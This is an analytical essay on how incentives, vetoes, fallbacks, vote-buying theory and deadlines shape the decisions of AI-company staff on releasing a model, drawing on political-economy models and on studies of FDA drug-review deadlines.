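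An outsider can also easily miss that more than one approver objects. If everyone must agree and the safety lead has already refused, the general counsel has no need to raise his own objection, so the minutes record only one. Once the company has answered it, the general counsel raises his and may seem to have changed his mind. The outsider should therefore ask whether each approver would have agreed if nobody else had objected.

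### When the approvers disagree about the probability

So far the approvers have shared one estimate of p. If their estimates differ, each approver's decision depends on how their own estimate compares with their own threshold, so the strictest approver may not be the one who refuses.

Suppose the safety lead has tested the model and puts the probability of harm at 0.015, below her threshold of 0.02. The head of security has watched attackers probe the company's network and puts it at 0.10, above her threshold of 0.04. Under a unanimous rule, the head of security blocks the release, even though she would tolerate twice as much risk as the safety lead. Getting her consent would require a payment of 0.10 × 75 − 3 = 4.5 points. Evidence that the attackers could not reach the model's weights might lower her estimate below 0.04, and she would then consent without payment.

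It would help to ask each approver how probable she thinks serious harm is and how probable it would have to be for her to refuse. A refusal alone doesn't show whether her estimate is high or her threshold is low, because her decision depends only on the product of p and H. An approver who sees a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 points will behave the same way as one who sees a 10 per cent chance of losing 50. The first might respond to legal protection that reduces her personal loss, and the second to another round of tests. Approvers may also revise their estimates when they learn how colleagues have voted, which makes voting on private evidence a harder problem than this one.

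### What it costs to move a decision

Political scientists and economists have studied the price of a collective decision by imagining someone who buys votes. Their results also apply to lawful incentives, since a promised promotion or budget can have the same effect on a vote as cash.

If every party must agree, someone buying their consent has to compensate each one that would lose from the change, and the strongest opponent gets the largest payment. *On Buying Legislatures* (Snyder, 1991) showed that under majority rule, a lobbyist who can offer each legislator a different amount pays the most to those slightly opposed to a change. The lobbyist pays nothing to strong supporters, who will vote for it anyway, or to strong opponents, whose votes aren't needed.

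In Snyder's model, legislators' preferred policies are spread evenly along a line from −0.5 to 0.5, and each legislator's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the policy and his position. Suppose the current policy is 0 and the lobbyist wants 0.4. Everyone to the right of 0.2 is closer to the new policy and supports it. To get half the votes, the lobbyist must also win those between 0 and 0.2. If dissatisfaction equals the squared distance, the lobbyist must pay 0.08 to the legislator at 0.1 and 0.16 to the one at 0. Under a unanimous rule, the lobbyist would need every vote, including that of the legislator at −0.5, who must be paid 0.56.

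A majority can be cheaper still if the buyer can offer more for decisive votes. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) gives the example of a developer who wants to buy a green space from three neighbours at a very low price. The sale needs two votes, and all three neighbours would lose by it. The developer offers each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote is decisive.

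Each neighbour then has a reason to vote yes. If the other two vote the same way, his vote can't change the outcome, so he may as well take the penny. If they split, his vote decides the sale and the developer covers his loss. All three therefore vote yes, no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays three pennies for a sale that every owner opposed. The trick fails if the sale needs all three votes, because then every yes is decisive and the developer owes everyone full compensation.

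The developer also loses the advantage if she can promise only a fixed sum for a yes vote, or a fixed sum if the sale goes through. She must then fully compensate two of the three neighbours. Holding people personally responsible for their votes also raises the price. Suppose each neighbour would lose 3 points if the sale went through, and another point in reputation if he voted yes, whatever the result. By Dal Bó's formula, the developer must now spend at least 3 points instead of almost nothing. If the loss of reputation were 10 points, she would have to spend 26. In a company, publishing each approver's vote might have this effect if the approvers cared what readers thought of them.

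Dal Bó also considers a committee that can switch to unanimity before it votes. If any one member can demand the switch, the developer can no longer get a sale approved when the neighbours would lose more in total than she gains. If the switch needs everyone's support, she only has to compensate one neighbour fully for blocking it.

Offers that depend on whose vote was decisive may be hard to make. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) rules them out and still finds that a majority can be cheap to buy. In its example, a proposal needs two votes out of three, and each member would lose some amount between 0 and 1, known only to him, if it passes. To be certain of two particular members, the buyer must offer each 1, for a total of 2. But if she offers all three slightly more than 8/27, the proposal also passes with certainty, at a total cost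 of about 0.89. Each member knows his vote will probably not be decisive, so he gives less weight to what he might lose. If the proposal needed all three votes, the buyer would have to offer each member 1, for a total of 3.

One application is to a chief executive who wants the board's approval. Directors who expect the others to approve anyway will support him in return for small favours. A large majority on a board or release committee is therefore weak evidence that its members thought the decision was good.

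*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) shows that if an opponent can always make the last offer, buying more votes than a bare majority can cost less, because a bare majority is easy to break. These theories also assume that the committee's vote decides the outcome, which is not true of an advisory body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

### Incentives on people who are not pivotal

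Doubling the commercial lead's benefit can still change the decision indirectly. He may write the release plan, pay for engineering work and choose which tests to run, and with more to gain he will do these things differently. The method therefore needs another step, which is to check whether these changes alter the safety lead's B, H or F, her estimate of p, or the proposal she has to judge.

Better safeguards might cut p from 0.05 to 0.015 but cost the commercial lead 12 points. With B at 10, the safer release is worth 10 − 0.75 = 9.25 points to him before he pays for the safeguards. That is 11.25 more than his fallback, so he doesn't pay. With B at 20, the gain is 21.25, so he does. The safety lead then accepts, and the company releases the model because the commercial lead's benefit doubled. If the safeguards cost 8 points, he would pay at either value of B, and if they cost 25, he would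 refuse at both.

He might also have an easier way to get her consent. If he could make her fallback bad enough by giving up 5 points, for example by having her excluded from later decisions, he would prefer that to giving up 12 for safeguards. The release would then go ahead with p still at 0.05. A company that hopes a sales bonus will encourage safety work has to make sure that pressuring the safety lead isn't easier than adding safeguards.

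Control over proposals matters most where nobody has a veto. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a chair who can put a series of proposals to a committee but needs majority support for each. If she can attach side benefits to her proposals and no member has a veto, she gets her favourite outcome, and under simple majority rule three rounds are enough. This works even though the members understand what she is doing, because in every round a majority prefers her proposal to what would otherwise follow. Giving the commercial lead more reason to push for a launch is therefore riskier if he chairs a committee that decides by majority than if the safety lead can veto the launch.

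People without a decisive vote can also affect the evidence. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) models a lobbyist who has no vote but influences a committee by designing a public experiment on the policy he favours. The members can then pay to learn more before they vote. In a dictatorial committee, only one member's vote affects the outcome, so the others have no reason to gather information. A product team that chooses the tests for a new model resembles the lobbyist. If the safety lead knows that three colleagues will outvote her, she has less reason to spend weeks looking for faults, unless she expects her findings to persuade one of them. A rule that makes her vote irrelevant may therefore leave the head of security, who does decide, with less evidence.

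An incentive that has no effect today can also matter once something else changes. In the original company, where both leads must agree, the new liability might cut the commercial lead's threshold to 0.04 without anyone noticing, because the safety lead is already refusing. If the company then raises the safety lead's benefit to 6, her threshold rises to 0.06. At a probability of 0.05 she now accepts, but the commercial lead refuses and the model stays unreleased.

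## How to establish the fallback and predict the compromise

An approver's threshold depends partly on F, the value she puts on the fallback. The examples so far have treated F as given. At a real company, an outsider has to find out what would happen if the leads failed to agree, and how much each of them would mind. The outsider can then often predict roughly where they will compromise.

### What happens if nobody agrees

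One way to identify the fallback is to ask what customers could use the day after a failed meeting. If the company sells nothing comparable, they would have no model to use. More often they would keep using an older model, which maintains revenue and makes waiting easier for the commercial lead. If selected users already have the new model, they may keep it, which makes the fallback a restricted release. The leads may also take their disagreement to the chief executive, in which case the fallback is a decision neither of them controls.

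The default rule is the natural starting point, but practice may differ from it. A rule requiring two signatures for a launch has less force if the launch goes ahead on a timer unless somebody cancels it. Managers can also reverse a rule without rewriting it, as they did before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, when engineers in effect had to prove that flying was unsafe.

A threat is not always the fallback. The commercial lead may threaten to go to the chief executive if the safety lead refuses, but he might not do it if he expects to lose.

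### What moves the fallback

A rival's release can change the fallback for both leads. Waiting becomes worse for the commercial lead because he loses customers in the meantime. The effect on the safety lead depends on what the rival has released. In the original example, releasing the model was worth −3 points to her, against a fallback of 0, with a 5 per cent chance of a harm that would lose her 100 points. Suppose the rival's model is so similar that she faces a 5 per cent chance of losing 70 of those 100 points whether or not her company releases its own. Her fallback is now −0.05 × 70 = −3.5, which is worse than −3, so she agrees to the release. If the rival's model is safe and does most of the good she hoped her company's model would do, her fallback improves and she has more reason to refuse.

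Announcing a launch date has a similar effect, because somebody then has to explain a delay that few people outside the company would otherwise have noticed. A commercial lead who announces a date makes the fallback worse for himself, but he may gain if colleagues would blame the safety lead for missing it. So it matters whether he can announce a date without her agreement.

A contract can change the fallback on a particular day. If the company must pay a customer a large penalty for not delivering the new model by 1 March, waiting becomes expensive only after that date. The penalty puts pressure on the safety lead only if she bears some of the cost or the blame. If a contract that gives selected users early access expires on 1 March, the fallback changes from a restricted release to no release. If the contract renews automatically, the fallback remains a restricted release.

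### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal published the standard theory of this kind of bargaining in 1978, and *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) restates it. One party, which political scientists call the agenda setter, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and the other accepts or vetoes it. A veto leaves the status quo in place. Each party has an ideal outcome and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it.

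To apply this to the imaginary company, put the breadth of a release on a scale from 0 to 10. At 0, nobody outside the company can use the model, and at 10 any customer can use all of its capabilities. The commercial lead wants 9 and the safety lead wants 3. If Q is the fallback, she accepts a proposal x when it is at least as close to her ideal as the fallback is:

|x − 3| ≤ |Q − 3|.

With a fallback of 0, failing to agree would leave her three steps from her ideal, so she accepts anything from 0 to 6. The commercial lead proposes 6, the value in that range nearest to his ideal. With a fallback of 2, she would be one step away and accepts only 2 to 4, so he proposes 4. With a fallback of 8, she would like a narrower release, but he won't propose one, and she would veto anything wider, so the release stays at 8.

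If the fallback is 0 and the safety lead makes the proposal, she proposes 3. The commercial lead accepts because 3 is nearer to 9 than 0 is. The right to propose is therefore worth three steps to her in this case.

| Fallback | What the safety lead accepts | Result if the commercial lead proposes | Result if the safety lead proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 3 |
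| 3 | Only 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | 9 | 8 |

At 6, the safety lead is exactly as far from her ideal as at 0, and the theory assumes that she accepts in that case. In practice, the commercial lead might offer slightly less than 6 to make sure she agrees.

When he proposes, the result falls from 6 to 3 as the fallback rises from 0 to 3, then rises again as the fallback rises further. A small release already running would therefore protect a safety lead who wants some release better than a total ban on outside use, because she could refuse more of his proposals without ending up worse off.

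### Why a worse fallback weakens an approver

An approver can refuse a proposal only by accepting the fallback, so anything that makes the fallback worse for her widens the range of proposals she will accept, even if her view of the model's dangers stays the same. Suppose the company has announced a launch date, and the safety lead would lose as much from being blamed for missing it as from moving two steps further from her ideal. With a fallback of 0, failure to agree is now as bad for her as a release five steps from her ideal, so she accepts anything up to 8. If the blame were as bad as three steps, she would accept 9, and the commercial lead would get everything he wanted.

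The effect also works in her favour. If the board praised well-argued refusals and she valued that praise at one step, failure to agree would be only as bad for her as a release two steps away, so she would accept nothing above 5.

A fallback can also be a gamble. Suppose a disagreement would go to the chief executive, who is equally likely to order a release at 9 or none. On average, the safety lead would end up (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5 steps from her ideal, so she accepts up to 7.5. The commercial lead would also end up 4.5 steps from his ideal on average, so he too prefers 7.5. The leads therefore settle without involving the chief executive, but what he might decide has moved the result from 6 to 7.5. If he had only a 20 per cent chance of siding with the commercial lead, the safety lead would accept no more than 6.6.

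### How well the theory fits a company

The agenda-setter model fits best when a product team writes one release plan and there is no time to write another. It fits less well when the safety staff can amend the plan or, as at OpenAI, recommend a narrower one.

Releases differ in more than breadth. A safety lead who would refuse a release at 8 might accept it with better monitoring or a promise of more testing staff. Once the leads can trade such things, a single scale no longer describes what they are bargaining over. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of a change than the exact result. For example, it implies that a new penalty on delay will widen the release if it falls on the safety lead and she is the one withholding consent, but will have no effect if it falls only on a commercial lead who already makes the proposals.

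It also assumes that the commercial lead knows what the safety lead will accept, that she can evaluate what he proposes, and that he makes only one proposal. Later theories drop these assumptions.

### Offering a choice when the limit is unknown

If the commercial lead doesn't know the safety lead's ideal, an ambitious proposal risks a veto and a cautious one may concede more than he needs to. He can instead offer several release plans and let her choose. Kartik and colleagues ask which set of options, or menu, is best for the proposer.

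Suppose the safety lead's ideal breadth of release is either 1 or 3 and the fallback is 0. She accepts up to 2 if her ideal is 1, and up to 6 if it is 3. The commercial lead thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is 1. If he proposes 6, it passes 40 per cent of the time, for an average breadth of 2.4. If he proposes 2, it always passes, for an average of 2. He can also offer her a choice between 2 and 4. If her ideal is 1, she takes 2. If it is 3, she finds the two plans equally good and takes 4 if she resolves the tie in his favour. The average is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8.

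The proposer cannot do better by offering a menu of 2 and 6, because a safety lead who wants 3 would choose 2. But if he thought the chance that her ideal was 1 was only 40 per cent, proposing 6 alone would give an average of 3.6, against 3.2 for a menu of 2 and 4. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* shows more generally that a proposer offers less choice when he thinks the approver is more likely to share his aims. A more risk-averse proposer offers more choice, because a wider menu makes a veto less likely.

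The proposer sometimes does best to let the approver choose any option between the status quo and his own ideal, for example when stricter ideals within that range are more likely than looser ones. In the case of the two leads, he would let her choose any breadth from 0 to 9, and she would pick her ideal. The approver then gets her way even though the proposer has all the formal bargaining power. Her advantage comes from his uncertainty about what she would accept, so if a safety lead tells colleagues exactly how much she would tolerate, the proposer may ask for that much in the next plan.

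### Plans that an approver cannot evaluate

A safety lead may also have to vote on a plan without knowing how dangerous it is. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) argue that she should then ask why the proposer chose this plan over the others he could have offered. If he had many to choose from, he may have picked one that suits him but leaves her worse off.

In the main example, each plan is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the approver, where x is a random number that averages 1. The status quo is worth 0 to both. About 86 per cent of possible plans benefit both sides, so the approver would accept one drawn at random. But the proposer sees all the plans, and if the approver can never evaluate his choice, he proposes the one with the highest x. With three plans, the highest x averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, so the approver still expects to gain about 0.17.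 With four, it averages about 2.08, so she expects to lose and refuses.

The paper mainly covers cases in which the proposer doesn't know whether the approver can judge his plan. Suppose there are eight plans and a 25 per cent chance that she can judge the one he proposes. If she always approved plans she couldn't judge, he would too often propose one that harmed her. If she always refused them, he could gain nothing from a harmful plan and would propose only good ones, which she should then approve. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, she approves about 17 per cent of the plans she can't judge. About 84 per cent of proposals would benefit both sides, but she approves only 34 per cent of all proposals.

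This leaves both worse off, with an average gain of 0.58 for the proposer and 0.10 for the safety lead. If he could bind himself to propose only plans that benefit both, they would get 1.47 and 0.53. Even a random draw from the eight plans would give him 0.90 and her 1.03, because she could trust the draw. A commercial lead may therefore have a selfish reason to pay for the safety lead's testers, since more of his plans would pass. Offering her a menu helps if it includes enough of the available plans, but a short menu can make her more suspicious and agreement less likely.

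The theory appears to conflict with the earlier example of a safety lead who signs because she has seen only a summary, but the two assume different fallbacks. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, the approver faces no penalty for refusing without an explanation. In a company where colleagues expect an explanation, an uninformed refusal carries a penalty, so she will approve more often. An outsider who learns that an approver can't evaluate the plans therefore also needs to know what penalty she faces for refusing in order to predict whether she will refuse too many or too few.

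The safety lead can sometimes get honest information from the product team by committing in advance. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022) gives an example with a policy maker and a biased adviser that also applies to a model release. The product team knows whether a model is safe enough for a wide release or suits only a restricted one, and the two cases are equally likely. The team gets 2 points from a wide release, 1 from a restricted one and 0 from none, regardless of the model. The safety lead gets 1 point if the release suits the model, −3 if it doesn't, and 0 if there is no release.

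If she had to guess, either kind of release would give her −1 on average, so she would refuse both. Suppose she instead promises to approve every restricted proposal and to approve a wide one only if a coin lands heads. The team can then expect 1 point from either proposal, so it has no reason to exaggerate. If it proposes honestly, she can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The promise would be hard to keep. When the team proposes a wide release, she would have to refuse it half the time despite now believing it is right, and her colleagues would press her to ignore the coin.

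### Several proposals in a row

The commercial lead may make another proposal after the first one passes. This gains him nothing if there are only two approvers, the options lie on a single scale and neither approver's preferences change. Once the release is at 6, the safety lead vetoes anything wider and the commercial lead vetoes anything narrower.

A committee without vetoes is more vulnerable. In Ali and colleagues' work on committee chairs, described earlier, each proposal that passes becomes the default for the next vote. One of their examples can be recast as a choice between no release and three release plans, A, B and C, that differ in several ways. The chair prefers C, then B, then A, then no release. Three members decide by majority vote.

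| Member | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No release | C | B | A |
| Second member | B | A | No release | C |
| Third member | A | No release | C | B |

The chair starts from no release and proposes A, then B, then C. All three proposals pass, although every member prefers no release to C. At the first vote, the members foresee that accepting A will lead to C, and that refusing it will leave the chair two more proposals, enough to get B. The first and third members prefer C to B, so they vote yes, and they vote yes twice more for the same reason. With only one proposal the chair would have got A, and with two she would have got B. If the first member had a veto, she would use it at once and the company would release nothing.

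The chair's power depends on there being a final round. In earlier work that Ali and colleagues cite, members can reopen a decision indefinitely, and this severely limits what the chair can get. They conclude that a chair without a natural deadline benefits from inventing a reason for one. She also benefits from combining issues, because a single vote on breadth, price and next year's budget gives her more room to play members off against each other than a vote on breadth alone. An outsider should therefore be suspicious if the person who proposes releases also sets the committee's deadline or adds matters that nobody disputes.

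### Releases that cannot be undone

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, or withdraw one capability or one customer's access, but it can't recall published weights, because other people have copies on their own machines and can remove the safeguards and share the copies.

The possibility of withdrawal affects what a cautious approver will accept. In the original example, the safety lead gained 2 points from release and lost 100 if serious harm occurred, so her threshold was 0.02. Suppose the company could withdraw the model at the first sign of harm, which would limit her loss to 20 points but also cost her the 2-point benefit. She now accepts if

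2 × (1 − p) − 20 × p ≥ 0,

so her threshold is 2/22, or about 0.09. She would agree at the shared estimate of 5 per cent, but would still refuse to publish the weights.

This assumes that someone would withdraw the model. If withdrawal needs the commercial lead's consent and she puts the chance of getting it at only 50%, her threshold falls to about 0.03 and she refuses again. Who has the authority to order a withdrawal matters more to her decision than whether the engineers can carry it out.

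The fallback matters more when the parties may change their minds. Suppose the leads have agreed on a release at 6, which continues unless both agree to change it. After six quiet months, the safety lead's ideal rises to 7. She now accepts anything from 6 to 8, and the commercial lead gets 8. If an alarming incident had instead lowered her ideal to 1, he could have refused a narrower release, and it would have stayed at 6. The release therefore widens after good news but doesn't narrow after bad news unless he is also persuaded. A safety lead who foresees this should ask for a narrower release at the start, or for the power to suspend access on her own.

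An expiry date is a common alternative, but it doesn't always help her. If a release at 8 ends automatically after three months, the fallback returns to 0 and the commercial lead can get only 6 when he proposes a new one. If a small trial at 2 expires, the fallback also returns to 0 and he again gets 6, when he would have got only 4 if the trial had continued. For the same reason, a commercial lead may not want to begin with a small permanent trial unless he expects it to change her mind.

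A restricted release can give her good reason to change it. *The Oracle's Gambit* explains why the order of access matters when a model can find flaws in software. A defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it, distribute it and wait for people to install it, while an attacker needs only a working attack. The attacker therefore tends to finish first if both get the model on the same day, but early access gives the defender a head start. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. Such work lowers the probability that a later, wider release will cause serious harm. The restricted stage also postpones sales, so the commercial lead may still want to keep it short.

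Whether financial pressure affects a release may also depend on how easily the release can be reversed. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a firm that can make cheap, easily reversed updates or occasional expensive changes that are harder to reverse, such as a move to a new base model. In the model, debt doesn't affect the timing of updates that a new owner could easily undo after a takeover. It can distort the timing of the larger changes, but the resulting loss cannot exceed the cost of switching after a takeover. These results are theoretical, and the model treats the firm as a single decider. If they hold for AI companies, an outsider should look for lenders' influence in major launches before minor updates.

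### Evidence from drug deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked to deadlines since 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. It promised to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within a set time. By 2008, that was ten months for most drugs and six for urgent ones. No law required it to meet the deadlines, but the fees paid for about half of its new drug reviews. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

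In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They found severe safety problems in 14 per cent of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3 per cent of the others, counting a drug if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label.

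The FDA replied that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted that the study had omitted "four or five" black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many as well. He published his raw data, a 151-page memo and new figures for 1993 to 2005. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives these figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others, or about 13 drugs and 11 drugs. With so few cases, a handful of missing warnings makes a noticeable difference, and the correction reduced the gap between the two groups from nearly fivefold to threefold.

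In a larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that drugs approved then again had more safety problems. They attribute this to the agency's incentives, since everyone can see a missed deadline and budget cuts may follow quickly, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and takes years to appear. They also took data on the FDA's advisory committees to suggest that deadlines hurt the last stage of review, when officials discuss a drug's risks and decide how to communicate them.

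In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, who had already disputed the 2008 study, argue that the follow-up contains clear data errors and leaves out other likely causes of the safety problems. In their own analysis with corrected data, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Drugs weren't randomly assigned to early or late approval, so those that raised harder questions may have taken longer to review and also been more dangerous. The objection could still be right even though Nardinelli worked for the agency whose decisions the study had questioned.

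Other evidence doesn't depend on the FDA's official deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times have more adverse effects, including deaths. This makes it more plausible that haste causes some of the harm, but it doesn't settle the argument about the FDA's data.

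A launch date probably puts more pressure on a safety lead than these deadlines put on drug reviewers. The FDA had promised only a decision, so it could meet its deadline by rejecting a drug, whereas a safety lead who rejects a model makes the company miss its launch date. In a Cato Institute summary of *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over time, or re-reviewing some approvals from busy periods before they become final. An AI company could similarly review a second time any model that its approvers accepted in the last days before a launch, while the model is still in restricted release and the company can withdraw it.

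## How to test incentives inside the company

Besides setting a launch date, a company can pressure an approver through pay, promotion, team funding or blame. Such an incentive affects her choice only if it changes the difference between what release and the fallback are worth to her. In the original example, the safety lead was 3 points short of agreeing to release. A pay rise worth 5 points would win her consent if she got it only on release, but it wouldn't change her acceptance threshold if she got it in either case.

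The table assumes that both leads must agree and that only the safety lead refuses.

| Incentive | Whose payoff changes | Direction | Direct effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch bonus for the commercial lead | His | Towards release | None, because he already agrees |
| Launch bonus for all staff | Both leads' | Towards release | Release, if she gets at least 3 points |
| Shares held by the safety lead | Hers | Either | Depends on what she would gain from a launch and lose from a disaster |
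| A chance to sell those shares soon after launch | Hers | Usually towards release | Possible release |
| Promotion for people who launch on time | Hers, if she wants the post | Towards release | Possible release |
| Computing power for her team if the model launches | Hers | Towards release | Possible release |
| Blame after an incident | That of whoever expects the blame | Against release | None, because she already refuses |
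| Protection for people who object | Hers | Against release | None, unless fear would have made her agree |

### Bonuses and shares

A launch bonus worth 10 points to the commercial lead would not change the decision, because the safety lead would still refuse. Now suppose the safety lead owns shares that would gain 4 points in value at launch and lose 10 points if serious harm later occurred. With a 5 per cent chance of harm, the shares give her an average gain of 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 points from release. That is more than the 3 points she needed, so she agrees and the decision changes.

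Shares can also leave her opposed. If serious harm would take 40 points off her holding, her average gain is only 4 − 2 = 2 points and she still refuses. But if she could sell soon after the launch, before any harm came to light, she would count the full 4 points and agree, even though the model would be just as dangerous. An outsider therefore needs to know when she can sell her shares as well as how many she has.

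A launch doesn't always raise the share price. Anthropic's shares rose the morning after it announced its delay in November 2026. A safety lead who expected investors to welcome a delay would have a financial reason to refuse to approve a launch.

High pay can make an approver less independent if refusing puts her job at risk. Suppose she has a 20 per cent chance of being dismissed if she refuses, and dismissal would cost her 15 points in salary and unvested shares. Refusing is then worth 3 points less to her, just enough to make her agree.

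### Promotion, budgets and blame

Promotion works like a bonus, except that someone decides later whether to give it. It may have little effect on a safety lead who doesn't want a higher post, but it can still affect her staff. Testers who hope to move to the product team have a reason to describe an ambiguous result mildly, which would lower her estimate of the risk.

Safety teams need computing power to test models, but product teams want it too. OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, reportedly struggled to get computing power when it was scarce. Promising the safety lead more computing power if the model is released gives her a reason to approve the release. If the company provides it before she decides, her team can run more tests, and the results may make her more or less willing to approve.

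Blaming the commercial lead for incidents can make him willing to give up more for safeguards if he decides alone, but less if the safety lead can veto any release without them. Suppose a launch is worth 12 points to him before he counts possible harm. The prospect of blame raises his loss from serious harm from 50 points to 300, and better safeguards could cut the probability of harm from 5 per cent to 1.5 per cent. If he decides alone, blame raises the most he would give up for the safeguards from 1.75 points to 7.5. If she has a veto, he would give up as much as 11.25 points without the added blame, because he couldn't launch otherwise. Blame lowers that to 7.5 because it makes even the safer launch less attractive to him.

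Protecting people who object leaves them better off if they refuse to agree. If the safety lead agreed because colleagues threatened her, a guarantee of protection that she believed would let her refuse again. Where the chief executive decides alone, protection matters because it makes a public resignation more likely.

In May 2024 OpenAI drew criticism for threatening, in its exit paperwork, to take back equity that departing staff had already earned unless they agreed not to disparage the company. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and would change the paperwork. Such a threat makes an adviser less likely to resign and speak out, so a chief executive risks less by overruling her.

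### Paying for what the company can measure

A company can easily measure sales and whether a launch happened on time, but the harm that a careful team prevented is much harder to measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who have several duties, only some of which their employer can measure well. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers paid this way to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

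In the model, a worker receives a fixed sum plus an amount α for each unit of measured output. Measurements contain errors, so the worker's income is uncertain, and a worker who dislikes risk needs extra pay to accept this. With one measure, the extra pay is

½ × r × α² × σ²,

where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. A strong incentive is therefore expensive if the measure is poor. If the worker had only one duty, the employer could simply choose a weaker incentive. But if two duties compete for the worker's attention, the employer may also have to weaken the incentive for the duty that is easy to measure, or the worker will neglect the other. A fixed wage can be the best arrangement even when the employer measures some output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

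Serious accidents are rare, so it is especially hard to reward teams for preventing them. Suppose a careless team's releases cause serious harm 5 per cent of the time, and a careful team's 1.5 per cent. If the company pays a bonus for each release that does no serious harm, the careless team gets it 95 per cent of the time and the careful team 98.5 per cent. Taking care raises a team's expected bonus by only 3.5 per cent of the full amount. The company would have to offer about 29 points for a harmless release to outweigh a 1-point reward for launching before the careful work is finished.

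The company can avoid this expense by reducing the reward for launching. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. If one manager is responsible for both launching and testing, removing his launch bonus gives him more reason to test, without anyone having to measure safety.

The employer can also divide the work between two workers. In their model, the best division gives one worker the most easily measured tasks and strong performance pay, and gives the other the remaining tasks and weaker incentives. This supports paying the commercial lead by results and the safety lead a salary. But the theory doesn't cover pressure between colleagues, and a large bonus gives the commercial lead more reason to keep pressing the safety lead to give in. The company could also undo the benefit by rating the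 safety lead on something measurable, such as how many reviews she finishes on time.

### Paying each side to make its case

A company could ask one team to argue for release and another to argue against it, and reward each if the decision goes its way, instead of asking everyone to be impartial. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued for this system, which resembles a trial with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, in *Advocates*. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) summarise and extend the argument in *Sequential Advocacy*.

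Suppose a model is already in restricted release. The chief executive widens the release if she sees only evidence in favour, withdraws the model if she sees only evidence against, and changes nothing if she sees both or neither. She can't write a contract that depends on the quality of the evidence, so she rewards investigators according to her decision.

Suppose also that an investigation of either side has a 50 per cent chance of finding something. A single investigator who studies only one side changes the decision half the time. If he studies both sides, he finds evidence only in favour 25 per cent of the time and only against 25 per cent of the time, so he still changes the decision half the time. The second investigation doubles his work without changing the decision more often, so a larger reward for changing it wouldn't persuade him to study both sides. With two advocates, each gets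 the decision he wants 25 per cent of the time. If an investigation takes each of them 1 point of effort, a reward of 4 points for winning is just enough to make it worthwhile.

Advocates have a reason to withhold evidence that helps the other side. A product team might not mention a test in which users bypassed the safeguards, while a safety team might not mention that it couldn't repeat its most alarming result. Beniers and colleagues assume that nobody can conceal evidence, so their theory leaves out this drawback. An opponent may discover what an advocate has hidden, but only with access to the model and the test records.

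They also consider the order in which the two teams work. If the product team has already made a strong case, the safety team can at best prevent a change, so it needs a reward for doing that. When both teams investigate at once, the company has to promise this reward in advance, and a team may then collect it without doing any work. If the product team reports first, the company can base the safety team's reward on what the product team found. This costs less, but it either takes longer or leaves each team less time to investigate.

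A system of advocates suits a company where the chief executive decides after hearing both sides. It works badly if the safety lead has a veto, because rewarding her for each release she stopped would encourage her to block harmless models too.

### Advisers who protect their reputations

An adviser may also be cautious because a failure would damage her career. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an expert who recommends either a risky option or a safe one. Her reputation rises if her employer takes the risk and succeeds, falls if it fails, and stays the same if the employer plays safe. If she gains G from a success, loses L from a failure and receives a bonus b only after a success, she recommends the risk when the probability of success is at least

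L / (G + L + b).

With G at 2, L at 6 and no bonus, she needs a 75 per cent chance of success. A bonus of 4 lowers this to 50 per cent. Without a bonus, caring more about her career doesn't change her advice, because she still needs 75 per cent when G and L both double. With the bonus, the same doubling raises the chance she needs from 50 to 60 per cent. How likely managers are to follow her advice doesn't affect these thresholds, because her reputation stays the same if they ignore her.

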